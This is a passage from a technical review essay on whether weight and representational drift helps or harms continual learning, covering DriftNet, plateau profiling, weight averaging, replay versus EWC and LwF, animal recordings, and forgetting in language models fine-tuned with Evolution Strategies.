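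Larger batches also mean fewer training steps, so this result is weaker evidence that drift matters than it seems. Each CIFAR-10 task has 10,000 training images, so an epoch takes 625 steps with batches of 16 and four with batches of 3,000. Du and colleagues do not mention adding epochs or raising the learning rate to compensate. Some of the drop may have occurred because the network learned each task less well to begin with. A fairer test would keep the number of steps the same and change only the noise.

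One of their comparisons comes close to this. Adding dropout while keeping the batch size at 3,000 raised the drift rate from 1.7 to 24.3 and accuracy from 51.9% to 60.4%. This is better evidence that increasing drift helps when drift is very low. But dropout was designed to reduce overfitting, so it might improve accuracy even if the extra drift had no effect.

Extra noise hardly changed accuracy when the batches were small. At a batch size of 16, dropout raised the drift rate from about 1,765 to 2,955, but accuracy did not change significantly. Across all the types of noise tested, accuracy ranged from 80.2% to 81.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.8% to 44.0% on CIFAR-100. DriftNet appears to need enough movement to make its checkpoints differ, which ordinary training with small batches seems to provide already.

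These results also need confirmation by other researchers. The Harvard laboratory of Jia Liu, one of the paper's senior authors, still lists *Drift to Remember* as a preprint on its publications page. No journal version or independent replication appears to have been published.

### Plateau profiling: using movement to decide which weights can change

Mashiach, Glickman and Tirer (2025), in *Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation Through Plateau Phase Activity Profiling*, measure how much each weight keeps moving after the loss has levelled off, and use this to decide how freely the weight may change during the next task. They argue that a weight that keeps moving on this plateau probably lies in a fairly flat direction of the loss, so new training can change it without much harm to performance on the old task.

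At each training step, the method calculates each weight's activity by multiplying the weight's movement by the slope of the loss along that weight, and then by exp(−25·ΔL²), where ΔL is the change in the loss on that batch. This last factor is 1 when the loss stays the same and about 0.1 when it changes by 0.3, so steps on the plateau count most. At the end of the task, the method combines the total size of each weight's activity with how much that activity varied, and rescales the result to a flexibility score *P* between 0 and 1.

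During the next task, the method multiplies the usual update to each weight by *r* + (1 − *r*)*P*, where *P* is the weight's score. In the first experiment *r* was 0.03, so a weight with a score of 1 received the full update and a weight with a score of 0 received 3% of it.

That experiment trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 and then on five tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each. Each task had its own output layer, so the network was always given the task's identity, unlike DriftNet. After all six tasks, accuracy averaged 77.2% with plateau profiling and 56.4% with ordinary training. Synaptic Intelligence, an older method that limits changes to the weights that lowered the loss most over the whole of training, averaged 75.5%. Mashiach and colleagues write that their method equalled or beat Synaptic Intelligence on every task, but their table shows that it scored lower on the fourth,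 with 75.1% against 78.6%.

In a second experiment, Mashiach and colleagues trained a larger network on 19 of the 20 broad categories in CIFAR-100, then on the five specific classes in the remaining category, and repeated this for every category. After the longest training runs, plateau profiling and Synaptic Intelligence preserved the old categories about equally well at the settings that most favoured retention (80.9% and 81.1%), but plateau profiling learned the new classes better (79.3% against 77.1%). However, they retrained the output layer on the old data before testing the old categories, so the test shows that the network still contained the information needed for the old task, but not that it could still do the task without this retraining.

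It is unclear whether the score finds flat directions. In plain gradient descent, a weight's movement is proportional to its slope, so the activity that the method measures is proportional to the square of the slope. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method, uses a large average squared slope as a sign that a weight is important and should stay where it is, whereas plateau profiling uses much the same sign to let the weight move. Activity matches the squared slope less closely in these experiments, because the Adam optimiser rescales each weight's steps. But a weight with no effect on the old task still has a slope of zero, so it gets a score of 0 and can barely move, although it is the safest weight to change.

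Scoring weights one at a time also misses flat directions that involve several weights. In the two-weight network at (1, 1), *a* and *b* have equal slopes and so get equal scores. Raising one weight while lowering the other barely harms task A, but the method cannot allow this without also allowing both to rise together.

Plateau profiling may work simply because it slows learning in most of the network. The scores are relative to the most active weight, so a few very active weights could leave nearly all the others with scores close to 0. Shuffling the scores at random among the weights would test this. If the shuffled scores worked equally well, the benefit would come from slower learning and not from any information in the drift. Mashiach and colleagues do not report such a test.

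Even if the scores are informative, this use of drift differs from the one in the strong claim. The movement on the plateau is only a measurement, and restricting how the weights move afterwards protects the old task.

### Averaging weights along the training path

Movement can also be useful because its errors can cancel out when checkpoints are averaged. If noise has pushed a weight 0.1 above its best value at one checkpoint and 0.1 below it at another, their average is the best value. Stochastic weight averaging applies this idea to all the weights. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) describes it as averaging checkpoints from a single training run, which tends to reach wider low-loss regions, and notes that the checkpoints must be sufficiently aligned.

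In the two-weight network, the weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both solve task A perfectly, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), multiplies the input by about 1.56 instead of 1. Weight averaging therefore works best when the checkpoints have not drifted far apart along a curved set of solutions. DriftNet avoids this problem by averaging the checkpoints' outputs instead of their weights, but it has to store and run all of them.

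Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, introduced Weight Space Consolidation, which combines weight averaging with partial resets. They designed it for developers who can afford to store a lot of old data but not to retrain from scratch. By their figures, renting a machine with eight A100 processors can cost more than $30 an hour, while storing a terabyte of data costs less than $25 a month.

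When a network trains on plenty of old data along with the new, it forgets much less but can have trouble learning the new task. It already fits the old examples well, so they produce little gradient. If new examples make up only a tenth of the mixture, their contribution to the average update shrinks to about a tenth of what it would be if the network trained on new data alone. Cho and colleagues argue that the weights then move too little between tasks. More movement would help in this case by making the new task easier to learn, rather than by reducing forgetting.

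At the start of each new task, Weight Space Consolidation stores the current weights and then trains the model for a short warm-up period. It ranks the weights by multiplying the size of each one's average gradient by its average squared gradient. The top 20% keep their new values, and the other 80% move halfway back to their stored values. Training then continues while the method keeps a running average of the weights, which replaces the final weights when the task ends. The method needs memory for only about two copies of the model.

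The partial reset undoes half the drift in 80% of the weights by moving each one halfway back to its value at the start of the task. Cho and colleagues found that resetting up to 80% of the weights caused little loss of accuracy, which suggests that much of the movement during a new task doesn't help the model learn it. On CIFAR-100, with 200 stored images per class, moving the weights halfway back scored 73.6%, compared with 71.9% for returning them all the way and 71.6% for giving them random values.

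Ranking the weights by how far they had moved worked almost as well as the gradient-based ranking for choosing which to reset (73.0% compared with 73.6%). Weight Space Consolidation is similar to plateau profiling, but it measures activity at the start of the new task instead of the end of the old one. It lets the active weights keep their learned values, whereas plateau profiling lets them move.

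In the main CIFAR-100 comparison, Cho and colleagues split the data into ten tasks and varied how much of the old data the network could use. With 40% of the old data, their method scored 74.5%, against 71.6% for plain replay, which also trains on old and new examples but does not reset or average the weights. With 80%, their method scored 77.7%, against 75.7% for plain replay. Their method took about as long to train as plain replay, and much less time than some methods that add new parts to the network for each task.

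Most of this gain came from averaging. With 60% of the old data, plain replay scored 73.3%. Resetting alone raised this only to 73.5%, averaging alone raised it to 75.0%, and doing both raised it to 76.1%. Unlike DriftNet's comparison with Stable, this experiment tests the method's parts separately and shows that averaging over the weights' movement is useful. But it does not show that more movement would be better, because Cho and colleagues did not vary the amount of drift on its own.

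Access to old data raised scores far more than averaging or resetting the weights did. Without any stored examples, Weight Space Consolidation scored 29.8%, compared with 26.1% for the replay baseline. Averaging and resetting added between two and four points in these comparisons, while access to 40% of the old data added about 45 points.

The method also worked on a language model, although its advantage over other ways of averaging was small. Cho and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.2 on eight tasks in sequence, including code completion, mathematics and summarising meetings. With access to 60% of the old data, their method averaged 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for plain replay and 0.44 for a simpler method that averaged weights during training. With only 20% of the old data, the simpler method did slightly better, scoring 0.40 to their method's 0.38. ICLR 2026,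 a major machine-learning conference, accepted *Forget Forgetting* as a poster.

The timing of weight averaging can matter as much as the averaging itself. Training language models to retrieve items severely damages their ability to handle ordinary text. In the experiments on such models in *ORBIT* (2026), only the two methods that averaged weights repeatedly during training kept useful performance on both retrieval and text. Averaging once at the end could fail, since a single average may not recover the old skill if the weights have already moved too far.

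## Replay, distillation and weight anchoring compared: is drift a cause of retention or a by-product?

Animals cannot save checkpoints of their brains, as DriftNet does of a network, but they keep old skills while the neural activity behind them changes. In one set of recordings, mice ran through a virtual maze they had learned, turning left or right according to a cue at the start. Many neurons in their parietal cortex fired at particular places along the way. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, which reanalyses these recordings, notes that 60% of the neurons with strong location tuning changed it within two weeks and 80% within 30 days, while the mice behaved much as before. Small changes to the readout, about 12–25% per session, could compensate for this drift.

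Findings like this raised the possibility that drift helps an animal learn new things without losing old ones. But some memories last with very little drift. Van der Veldt and colleagues point to the exceptionally stable spatial tuning of bats that fly fixed routes, and to neurons in monkeys that keep responding selectively to faces for months. Drift is therefore not necessary to keep a memory, though it might still help. Artificial networks allow a more direct test, because researchers can choose how a network is kept from forgetting old tasks and then measure how much its activity changes.

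### What each method protects and what it leaves free

Replay mixes old examples into the new training to protect the network's answers to them. A weight change that makes those answers worse raises the loss, and later training steps correct it. Replay doesn't reverse changes that leave the answers the same, so the weights can keep drifting.

*Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) introduces LwF, a method that needs no old examples, for cases where the old data is missing, private or too bulky to keep. Before training on a new task, LwF runs the new images through the old network and records the probabilities it gives for the old task's classes. A network trained to tell cats from dogs will give some probability of "cat" even for a picture of a kitchen, and that probability, though useless as a label, records what the network computes. Training then lowers the loss on the new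 task while keeping the old-task outputs close to the recorded ones. This is a form of distillation, which means training one network to reproduce another's outputs. All the weights can move, but the method constrains the old-task outputs only on the new images, which may be a poor sample of the old task.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) anchors the weights themselves. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, train a network on task B after task A by minimising

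total loss = loss on task B + Σᵢ (λ/2) *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θ′ᵢ)².

θᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, θ′ᵢ is its value at the end of task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. *F*ᵢ, which comes from the Fisher information, estimates how important the weight is to task A. It is an average squared slope, and near a minimum it approximates the curvature of task A's loss along that weight. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on more important weights.

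When Kirkpatrick and colleagues pulled every weight back equally, the network kept much of task A but could not learn task B properly. With EWC, which pulls some weights back more strongly than others, it did both. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication under the same title, also found that EWC greatly reduces forgetting, though the network learns new tasks slightly less well. Anchored weight decay, a method for language models, likewise pulls weights towards earlier values.

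*Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) describes replay and EWC as dual methods, with replay constraining the model through data and EWC through its weights. But they permit different movements. In the two-weight network, both weights have an *F* of 1 for task A at (1, 1). Moving to (2, 0.5) leaves the network's performance on task A perfect, so replaying examples of that task would add nothing to the loss, whereas EWC with λ = 1 adds 0.625. Like plateau profiling, EWC treats each weight separately, so it penalises raising both weights by 0.1 as much as raising one and lowering the other by the same amount, although the second move is far less harmful.

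The anchor also has an advantage, because it can protect an old task that nobody remembered. Moving to (2, 0.5) would ruin a second old task that uses the network's hidden value. EWC resists this move regardless, while replay would prevent the damage only if its store included examples of that task. But EWC's protection is accidental, and it fails for any weight that EWC wrongly treats as unimportant. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found evidence of such errors in a network trained to play the video game Breakout. They randomly changed the weights in directions that were irrelevant according to the Fisher information. This should not have affected the score, but it lowered the score as much as random changes that merely favoured the less important weights.

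### How much activity drifts under each method

Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, compared all three methods with unprotected training. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on 100 classes from the ImageNet collection of photographs, split into 20 tasks of five classes each. After every task, they showed the network the same held-out images from task 1 and recorded its internal activity, so any change in activity had to come from the weights. They ran each condition on ten networks with different random starting weights.

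Without protection, the network learned each new task and quickly lost the earlier ones. Replay, with 300 stored images per class, gave the best overall retention, yet the activity for task-1 images moved further from its original pattern with each new task. With LwF, the network forgot less than it did without protection, and its activity drifted at an intermediate rate. EWC kept the activity almost unchanged, but the network learned later tasks poorly. Under replay and LwF, the later layers drifted faster than the early ones.

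The poor result for EWC reflects how strongly Si and Qin applied it. They set λ to 500,000 and kept a separate penalty for every earlier task, so by the last task each weight was subject to 19 penalties. Loke and colleagues found much less harm, so a weaker penalty might have allowed more drift and more learning. Si and Qin treat EWC as an example of a nearly frozen network, not as a fair competitor to replay.

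Much of the drift under replay preserved the relations between images. Si and Qin tested whether images that produced similar activity at one checkpoint still did so at another, using a score that equals 1 when these similarities are unchanged. In the last three of the network's four stages, the score was 0.87–0.97 from one task to the next and about 0.68–0.80 across all 20 tasks. The activity for individual images changed considerably more. Rotating all the activity together, as in Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network, would change every image's activity but leave the score at 1. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* describes earlier findings in mice that also fit this pattern.

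Si and Qin then trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves and so respond over time. Each had 256 units and learned 18 tasks based on laboratory experiments, such as responding toward a stimulus, responding in the opposite direction, or waiting before deciding. Replay used 300 stored trials from each earlier task, about 1% of the number generated for training.

This small store kept nearly all the accuracies, across tasks and checkpoints, at 0.95 or above. The few exceptions were temporary. For example, the network did worse at responding towards a stimulus just after it had learned to respond away from one. Without replay, accuracy on most of the old tasks fell to near chance. With replay, the correlation between a trial's activity at the first and last checkpoints still fell to 0.59, where 1 would mean an identical pattern. The timing of each unit's activity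 within a trial changed most, with a correlation of about 0.43, while the units' average activity levels changed least, with a correlation of about 0.63.

These networks changed a great deal and forgot almost nothing, which is good evidence that drift need not cause forgetting. Replay was correcting errors on the old tasks throughout, so the result is not evidence that drift prevented forgetting. EWC and LwF did not work reliably enough in the recurrent networks for a useful comparison, so the ranking of methods by drift is based only on the image networks.

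### Holding old activity still during replay

Replay and EWC differ in many ways besides drift. Si and Qin therefore ran a second experiment that varied drift within replay. After task 1, they saved the activity that a fixed set of task-1 images produced in the last two stages of the image network. They trained on all later tasks with

total loss = replay loss + λₐ × (average squared change in activity ÷ average squared size of the saved activity).

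A larger λₐ held the activity closer to its saved pattern. Unlike EWC, this penalty did not directly restrict the weights, which could move as long as the activity for those images stayed the same.

As Si and Qin raised λₐ, the activity drifted less and accuracy on task 1 at the end of training did not fall, but accuracy on the new tasks did. They measured accuracy on each new task at its peak while the network was training on that task, so the drop means that the network learned the new tasks less well, not that it forgot more afterwards.

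If drift had been protecting task 1, suppressing it should have made the network forget more of task 1, but it did not. The experiment therefore links drift to the capacity for new learning and does not support the claim that drift protects memory. It does not rule that claim out either, because holding the activity still also protects task 1 and could have made up for any protection lost with the drift. Replay was protecting task 1 too, which left little forgetting for drift to prevent. The experiment also does not show how the anchor affected retention of the tasks learned after task 1.

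Even the link to learning has two explanations. Drift might help the network find capacity for new tasks. Or new learning might require changes to weights that old tasks also use, and drift in the old tasks' activity might be a side effect. In that case, the drift itself would be useless, but the penalty would block useful weight changes along with it. Si and Qin accept that their results fit both explanations, and that another kind of anchoring might suppress drift with less harm to new learning. To distinguish between the explanations, they propose varying drift while matching retention, new-task performance and the distance the weights travel.

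*Natural continual learning* (2021), an earlier method, suggests that activity can stay stable without much harm to new learning. It combines a pull towards the old weights with updates that favour flat directions for the old tasks. In recurrent networks that learned to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits, it kept the activity for old tasks stable, while replay let it drift continuously. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, it averaged 78.4% across all the tasks, almost as good as the 78.8% from training on them all together. A stricter method in the same experiments produced almost no drift on early tasks, even after 15 tasks, but learned the later ones less well. It appeared to protect more directions than the old tasks needed. The damage to new learning may therefore come from restricting the wrong movements, and drift may be only a rough sign of how many movements a method restricts.

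Si and Qin also made the problem easier by telling the network which task each image came from, so it chose among only five classes. Such help can greatly change the results. In one of the digit tests in *Natural continual learning*, EWC averaged 98.7% when the network knew which pair of digits to choose from, against 81.6% for unprotected training. When it had to choose among all ten digits, EWC scored 20.1% and unprotected training 19.9%. Si and Qin warn that drift might also look different without task labels. They also did not vary the order of the tasks.

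### Comparing methods at equal retention

A method that retains more of task 1 may drift less because it is tuned more conservatively. Si and Qin did not match their methods for retention, new learning or weight movement. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues had already matched retention approximately in *Keep Moving* (2023). They trained an image network on 11 tasks, varied the strength of each method, and compared settings that left similar accuracy on the first task.

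Networks trained with replay kept learning new tasks well even when they retained the first task very well, and their activity continued to change substantially. EWC and Synaptic Intelligence achieved high retention only by sacrificing some new learning, and they restricted changes in activity much more than replay did. LwF also restricted these changes, and its strongest settings somewhat reduced the networks' ability to learn.

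Anthes and colleagues split each change in activity into a part that changes the answer from the old task's output layer and a part that does not. Suppose the output layer adds up two hidden units. Raising both changes the answer, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount does not. The second kind of change cannot cause forgetting while the old output layer stays fixed, but EWC restricted both kinds.

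They then controlled the two kinds of change separately in a small linear network, which learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9. Blocking only the changes that affected the old outputs preserved the first task about as well as freezing the hidden layer, without making the second harder to learn. Blocking the harmless changes as well hindered learning of the second task without helping the first. A deeper network gave similar results, although blocking the harmful changes slightly reduced performance, partly because the researchers could only estimate which changes were harmful.

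This experiment comes closer than Si and Qin's to testing the strong claim, because it varied the amount of harmless drift while blocking harmful movement. With more drift, learning improved and retention stayed the same. Drift could hardly have improved retention in the linear network, where harmless movement is mathematically guaranteed to leave the old outputs unchanged. A benefit might still have appeared later if the drift had moved the network to weights less vulnerable to further training, but the experiment ended after two tasks.

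### The case that drift is a by-product

Van der Veldt and colleagues sort continual-learning methods by whether they allow the activity for old tasks to change:

- **Incompatible with drift:** freezing the part of a network that learned a task, or anchoring its important weights, as EWC does.
- **Compatible with drift:** replay, methods that preserve outputs, such as LwF, and methods that restrict updates to directions that do not disturb old tasks.
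- **Likely to cause drift when combined with a method that prevents forgetting:** resetting weights or adding noise to keep a network able to learn.

Replay can tolerate drift because it lets later layers adjust when activity in earlier layers changes. *Natural continual learning* gives a more general reason, which is that anchoring favors the weights the network had when it first learned a task, while replay treats all weights that produce the same outputs as equally good.

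Si and Qin's experiments are largely consistent with this classification, but "incompatible" is too strong for weight anchoring. How much drift EWC permits depends on λ, and it barely penalizes changes to some weights. Anthes and colleagues also found that LwF restricted activity much more than replay did, so it is less permissive than its place beside replay suggests.

The experiments support van der Veldt and colleagues' view that drift is a by-product. Unprotected training moves the weights but makes the network forget old tasks, so movement alone does not preserve them. *Natural continual learning* preserves old tasks with stable activity, so drift is not necessary either. Networks that drift and still remember also have a known protection against forgetting: stored examples, recorded outputs or a limit on harmful updates.

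### What a defender of useful drift can answer

Drift could still add some protection against forgetting. In Natrajan and Fitzgerald's simulation, the networks that drifted kept their old memories better, which supports this idea. Poungtubtim, Brady and Serences (2026), in *Representational drift helps neural networks find stable and sparse solutions*, argue for a similar benefit in networks that perform a visual memory task. The replay experiments are a poor test of this idea because replay repairs any damage as it occurs. A better test would let some networks drift under replay while holding others still, then stop replay in both groups and compare how fast they forget during further training.

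The defender can also argue that retention is the wrong measure, because a network that remembers everything but can no longer learn has also failed at continual learning. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), networks trained on thousands of ImageNet-based tasks in sequence became much worse at learning new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting selected parts of the network to new random values during ordinary training. Van der Veldt and colleagues compare such resets to the constant turnover of connections in the brain. They expect that combining resets with replay would produce a network that keeps learning, remembers old tasks and drifts. Si and Qin's sequences of 18 and 20 tasks are probably too short to show whether drift has this kind of long-term benefit.

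This is the defender's most promising argument, but it supports only movement that restores the ability to learn, as resets do. Ordinary drift away from the starting values may itself cause the loss of plasticity.

Animal experiments also give the defender some support. GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026), in *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, inhibited one type of cell that feeds into the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, while mice explored familiar virtual environments. Drift in the hippocampus fell markedly, so other parts of the brain's circuitry control it and it is not just noise in the drifting cells. But the drift was concentrated around the transitions between episodes, and GoodSmith and colleagues think it helps distinguish repeated experiences. That would make drift useful, but it would not make it a way to protect old memories.

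The by-product view also has difficulty explaining some evidence from animals. If drift is a side effect of new learning, more learning should produce more drift. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite work by Pashakhanloo that suggests this happens in artificial networks, but they also cite a study in which exposing mice to new environments slowed the drift in their neural activity for a familiar one. They call for experiments that give animals new tasks with measurable performance, which would show whether the old skill stays intact while the neural activity behind it changes.

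## Random drift in language models trained by Evolution Strategies

In Si and Qin's experiments, replay corrected any damage that drift did to the old tasks. Evolution Strategies (ES) usually lacks this correction because it scores a model only on the target task. It also moves a language model's weights much further than the usual reinforcement learning methods do, and mostly at random. Researchers can predict the length of this random movement and vary it without changing the task, so they can use ES to test fairly directly whether drift protects old skills.

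### How Evolution Strategies moves the weights

ES works by trial and error. At each step it makes *N* copies of the model, called the population, and adds different random numbers to all the weights of each copy. It scores every copy on the target task, then moves the model's weights towards the copies that did better than average and away from the others:

new weights = old weights + (α/*N*) × (*z*₁ε₁ + *z*₂ε₂ + … + *z*ₙε*ₙ*), with one term for each of the *N* copies.

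Each ε is one copy's list of random numbers, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which ES shrinks before adding them to the weights. Each *z* is that copy's standardised score (its score minus the population's average, divided by the population's standard deviation). The step size is α.

Suppose there are only two copies, and they solve 60% and 40% of the problems. Their standardised scores are +1 and −1. If the random number for a certain weight was 0.5 in the better copy and −0.3 in the worse one, that weight moves by (α/2) × (0.5 + 0.3), or 0.4α, even if it had nothing to do with the difference in scores. If the copies had solved 50.1% and 49.9% of the problems, their standardised scores and the size of the step would have been the same. ES therefore keeps taking steps of the same size when there is almost nothing left to learn.

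Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard reinforcement learning method for language models, randomly samples answers rather than randomly changing weights as Evolution Strategies does. It samples a group of answers to each prompt from a single model, standardises their rewards within the group, and uses the gradient to make the above-average answers more likely. A weight that doesn't affect those answers has a gradient of zero, so the reward doesn't move it. If all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the reward for that prompt doesn't move any weights.

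ES never computes a gradient, so it needs little more memory than running the model does. This makes it a candidate for training models that are already deployed.

### Forgetting after the new task is learned

Abdi and colleagues trained the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 examples of Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They measured forgetting with HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. With ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its peak after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, for a total drop of about 10% from its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

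After 500 steps, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. GRPO left about 95% of the weights within a millionth of their old values, while ES changed most of them by more than that. Abdi and colleagues conclude that these large, widespread changes cause the forgetting.

Weight drift and forgetting occurred together in the experiment, but ES and GRPO differ in other ways that could affect forgetting. The GRPO runs included a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, which directly discourages changes in behaviour. The experiment also used only one prior task and one population size, 30.

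Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained Qwen3-4B without the KL penalty on four tasks in a row: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry, and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. They used 200 examples and 100 ES steps for each task. After each task, they tested the model on two benchmarks it had not trained on: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about things like length and format.

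Under ES, MMLU accuracy fell after every task, from 77.5% at the start to 73.8% at the end. Under GRPO, it rose slightly, to 78.3%. But on IFEval, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so these changes represent about 12 prompts gained and seven lost. The drop on MMLU represents about 520 of its 14,042 questions, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

With ES, accuracy also fell on tasks learned earlier in the sequence. Averaged over three runs, accuracy on Countdown fell from 74.5% just after ES had trained on it to 64.9% after the other three tasks, although the final figure varied a lot between runs. With GRPO it rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. In a single run on a Llama model with about 3 billion weights, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% with ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% with GRPO. These losses are not small, although Hoy and colleagues describe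 100-step ES as comparatively stable, and it is more stable than their 300-step version.

### The random-walk law

Hoy and colleagues explain the large movement with a formula that has no adjustable parameters. In one step, a weight that has no effect on the score moves by α/*N* times the sum of its random numbers, each multiplied by that copy's standardised score, *z*. The random numbers are independent of the scores and have a variance of 1, so the variance of the sum is *z*₁² + *z*₂² + …, which always equals *N* because of how ES standardises the scores. The variance of the weight's movement is therefore (α²/*N*²) × *N*, or α²/*N*.

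If this holds for all *d* weights in the model, the expected squared length of one step is α²*d*/*N*. Successive steps are independent, so their squared lengths add up on average, and after *T* steps

expected squared distance = α²*dT*/*N*.

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075, *N* = 30 and a model with 4.02 billion weights. The squared distance should then grow by about 75.4 per step, or 7,540 per task. Taking square roots gives the predictions below.

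| After training on | ES steps so far | Predicted distance | Measured distance, ES | Measured distance, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 100 | 86.8 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 200 | 122.8 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 300 | 150.4 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| BoolQ | 400 | 173.7 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

All the predictions are within 1% of the measurements, even though the derivation assumes that no weight affects the score. The task hardly affects how far the weights move. In longer runs of 500 steps on two models, the squared distance grew in an almost perfectly straight line, at a rate within 4% of the prediction.

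Evolution Strategies can learn despite moving almost entirely at random because the useful parts of its steps all point the same way, while the random parts mostly cancel. Even if differences in score came entirely from a single constant slope in the reward, only about eight billionths of each step's squared length would lie along that slope. Each step is about 8.7 long, so 100 steps in a straight line would cover 870, but 100 random steps end up only about 87 from the start. Useful movement along the slope could reach at most about 0.075 in those 100 steps, which can be enough because the reward changes quickly in that direction.

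The same formula helps explain why Abdi and colleagues saw performance on HellaSwag decline after performance on Countdown had levelled off. The squared distance grows at a constant rate, so about 60% of it would have built up in the last 300 of the 500 steps.

The weights in the layers that rescale a model's internal activity don't follow the law. They moved quickly at first and then levelled off, particularly in the Llama model. These layers contain very few of the weights, so they barely affect the total. Hoy and colleagues interpret the levelling off as a sign that the task constrains these weights. If the reward falls whenever a weight moves too far, each step pulls it back a little, and its random walk stays within bounds.

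### No barrier between the two solutions

Hoy and colleagues also tested models whose weights lay on the straight line between the final ES model and the final GRPO model. On all four training tasks, the accuracy of these models was about what a straight line between the two endpoints' accuracies would predict, or higher. If the endpoints had been separate solutions with bad weights in between, accuracy would have dropped along the way, as it does halfway between (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) in the two-weight network.

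The two methods also moved the weights in almost perpendicular directions. These results suggest that most of the ES movement was in directions that are flat for the training tasks. Those directions may not be flat for other tasks, and the model's MMLU score had fallen by 3.7 points by the end of the ES run.

To test how weight movement affects general skills, Hoy and colleagues moved a model's weights along the ES direction, the GRPO direction and random directions. MMLU and IFEval accuracy declined similarly along the ES and random directions. For a given distance, moving along the GRPO direction reduced accuracy more than either. GRPO preserved MMLU accuracy better than ES in training because it moved the weights only about a hundredth as far.

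The curvature formula implies that damage from small random movements grows with the squared distance. If so, the MMLU score should fall by about the same amount with each task. The actual losses were uneven, at 0.5, 0.8, 1.6 and 0.8 points, but there is no sign of the model settling into weights where further drift does less harm.

### Larger populations forget less

The law suggests that using a larger population would reduce drift without changing the task or the number of steps. Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, tried this on Qwen2.5-3B, training it on Countdown for 500 steps and testing it on six other tasks. With a population of 30, average accuracy on those six tasks fell by 5.2 points, with a spread of 4.7 across three runs. With 128 it fell by 0.6, and with 256 it rose by 0.3. Countdown accuracy also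 rose slightly more with the larger populations.

All the authors work at the AI lab of Cognizant, a technology services company. The lab developed the version of ES that Abdi and colleagues and Hoy and colleagues used. Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026) promotes the method as "a realistic option for production systems", so the company has a commercial interest in showing that ES does not cause forgetting. The lab has published its code, and its paper reports both favourable and unfavourable results, but its framing calls for some caution.

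Schweighofer and colleagues found that GRPO can also cause forgetting. When they used it to train the same Qwen model on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.1 points on average (with a spread of 9.0). ES training on ProofWriter lowered it by only 0.3 points. GRPO training on Countdown also lowered a Llama model's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, by 7.6 points. Random drift is therefore not the only way a model can lose a skill. But ES caused more forgetting overall. Across all the models and tasks in the comparison, the median change on prior tasks was −2.5 points for ES with a population of 30 and +0.3 for GRPO.

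### Does recovery mean that the skill was preserved?

Lost skills can come back. In one run on Countdown, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over the first 300 steps and had returned to its original level by step 500. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore describe the loss as "performance drift" rather than irreversible forgetting.

The weights did not return to their starting values when the HellaSwag score recovered. By the random-walk law, a model with 3 billion weights would have been about 87 from its starting point at step 300, when accuracy was down, and 112 at step 500, when accuracy was back to its old level. This is a good example of the weak claim, since the weights had moved a long way by step 500 and HellaSwag accuracy was intact.

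It also suggests that the skill never fully disappeared, because the training included no HellaSwag examples and so gave the model little to relearn it from. Part of the drop may reflect a change in how the model answered rather than a loss of knowledge. The scoring program took the first digit from 0 to 3 anywhere in the response as the answer, so a model that had started discussing the options before choosing one could lose points even if it could still identify the right ending. Schweighofer and colleagues do not report a test that separates these explanations. One such test would compare the probabilities the model gives to the four endings, which don't depend on how it phrases its answer.

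But we should also expect random fluctuation to produce recovery in some runs. Suppose a skill depends mainly on where the weights lie along a few directions. A random walk along one direction often crosses its starting point again, and the skill would return when it did, but further drift could erase it just as easily. The typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the skill gets worse on average even though it recovers in some runs.

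The repeated runs fit this description better than they fit a general tendency to recover. By the end of three runs with the same settings, HellaSwag accuracy had fallen by an average of 8.2 points, with a spread of 9.0. If the run that recovered was one of the three, the other two must have finished about 12 points down on average. On the smaller Qwen model that Abdi and colleagues had used, the average fall was 9.7 points (spread 3.4), close to their original finding. On the Llama model it was 12.6 points with a spread of only 2.0, so all three runs must have ended well below where they started.

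To show that something was actively preserving accuracy on HellaSwag, the researchers would need to find many runs in which accuracy had fallen by a certain step and show that it reliably improved afterwards. Nobody seems to have done this. A model released at step 300 would be 8 points worse at HellaSwag, even if more training would have restored its accuracy by step 500.

### Anchored weight decay

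Schweighofer and colleagues also propose a cheaper remedy than a large population. Anchored weight decay (AWD) follows each ES step with a small pull back towards the original weights:

new weights = weights after the ES step − αλ × (weights after the ES step − original weights).

With their settings, α = 0.0005 and λ = 10, each pull undoes 0.5% of the total movement so far.

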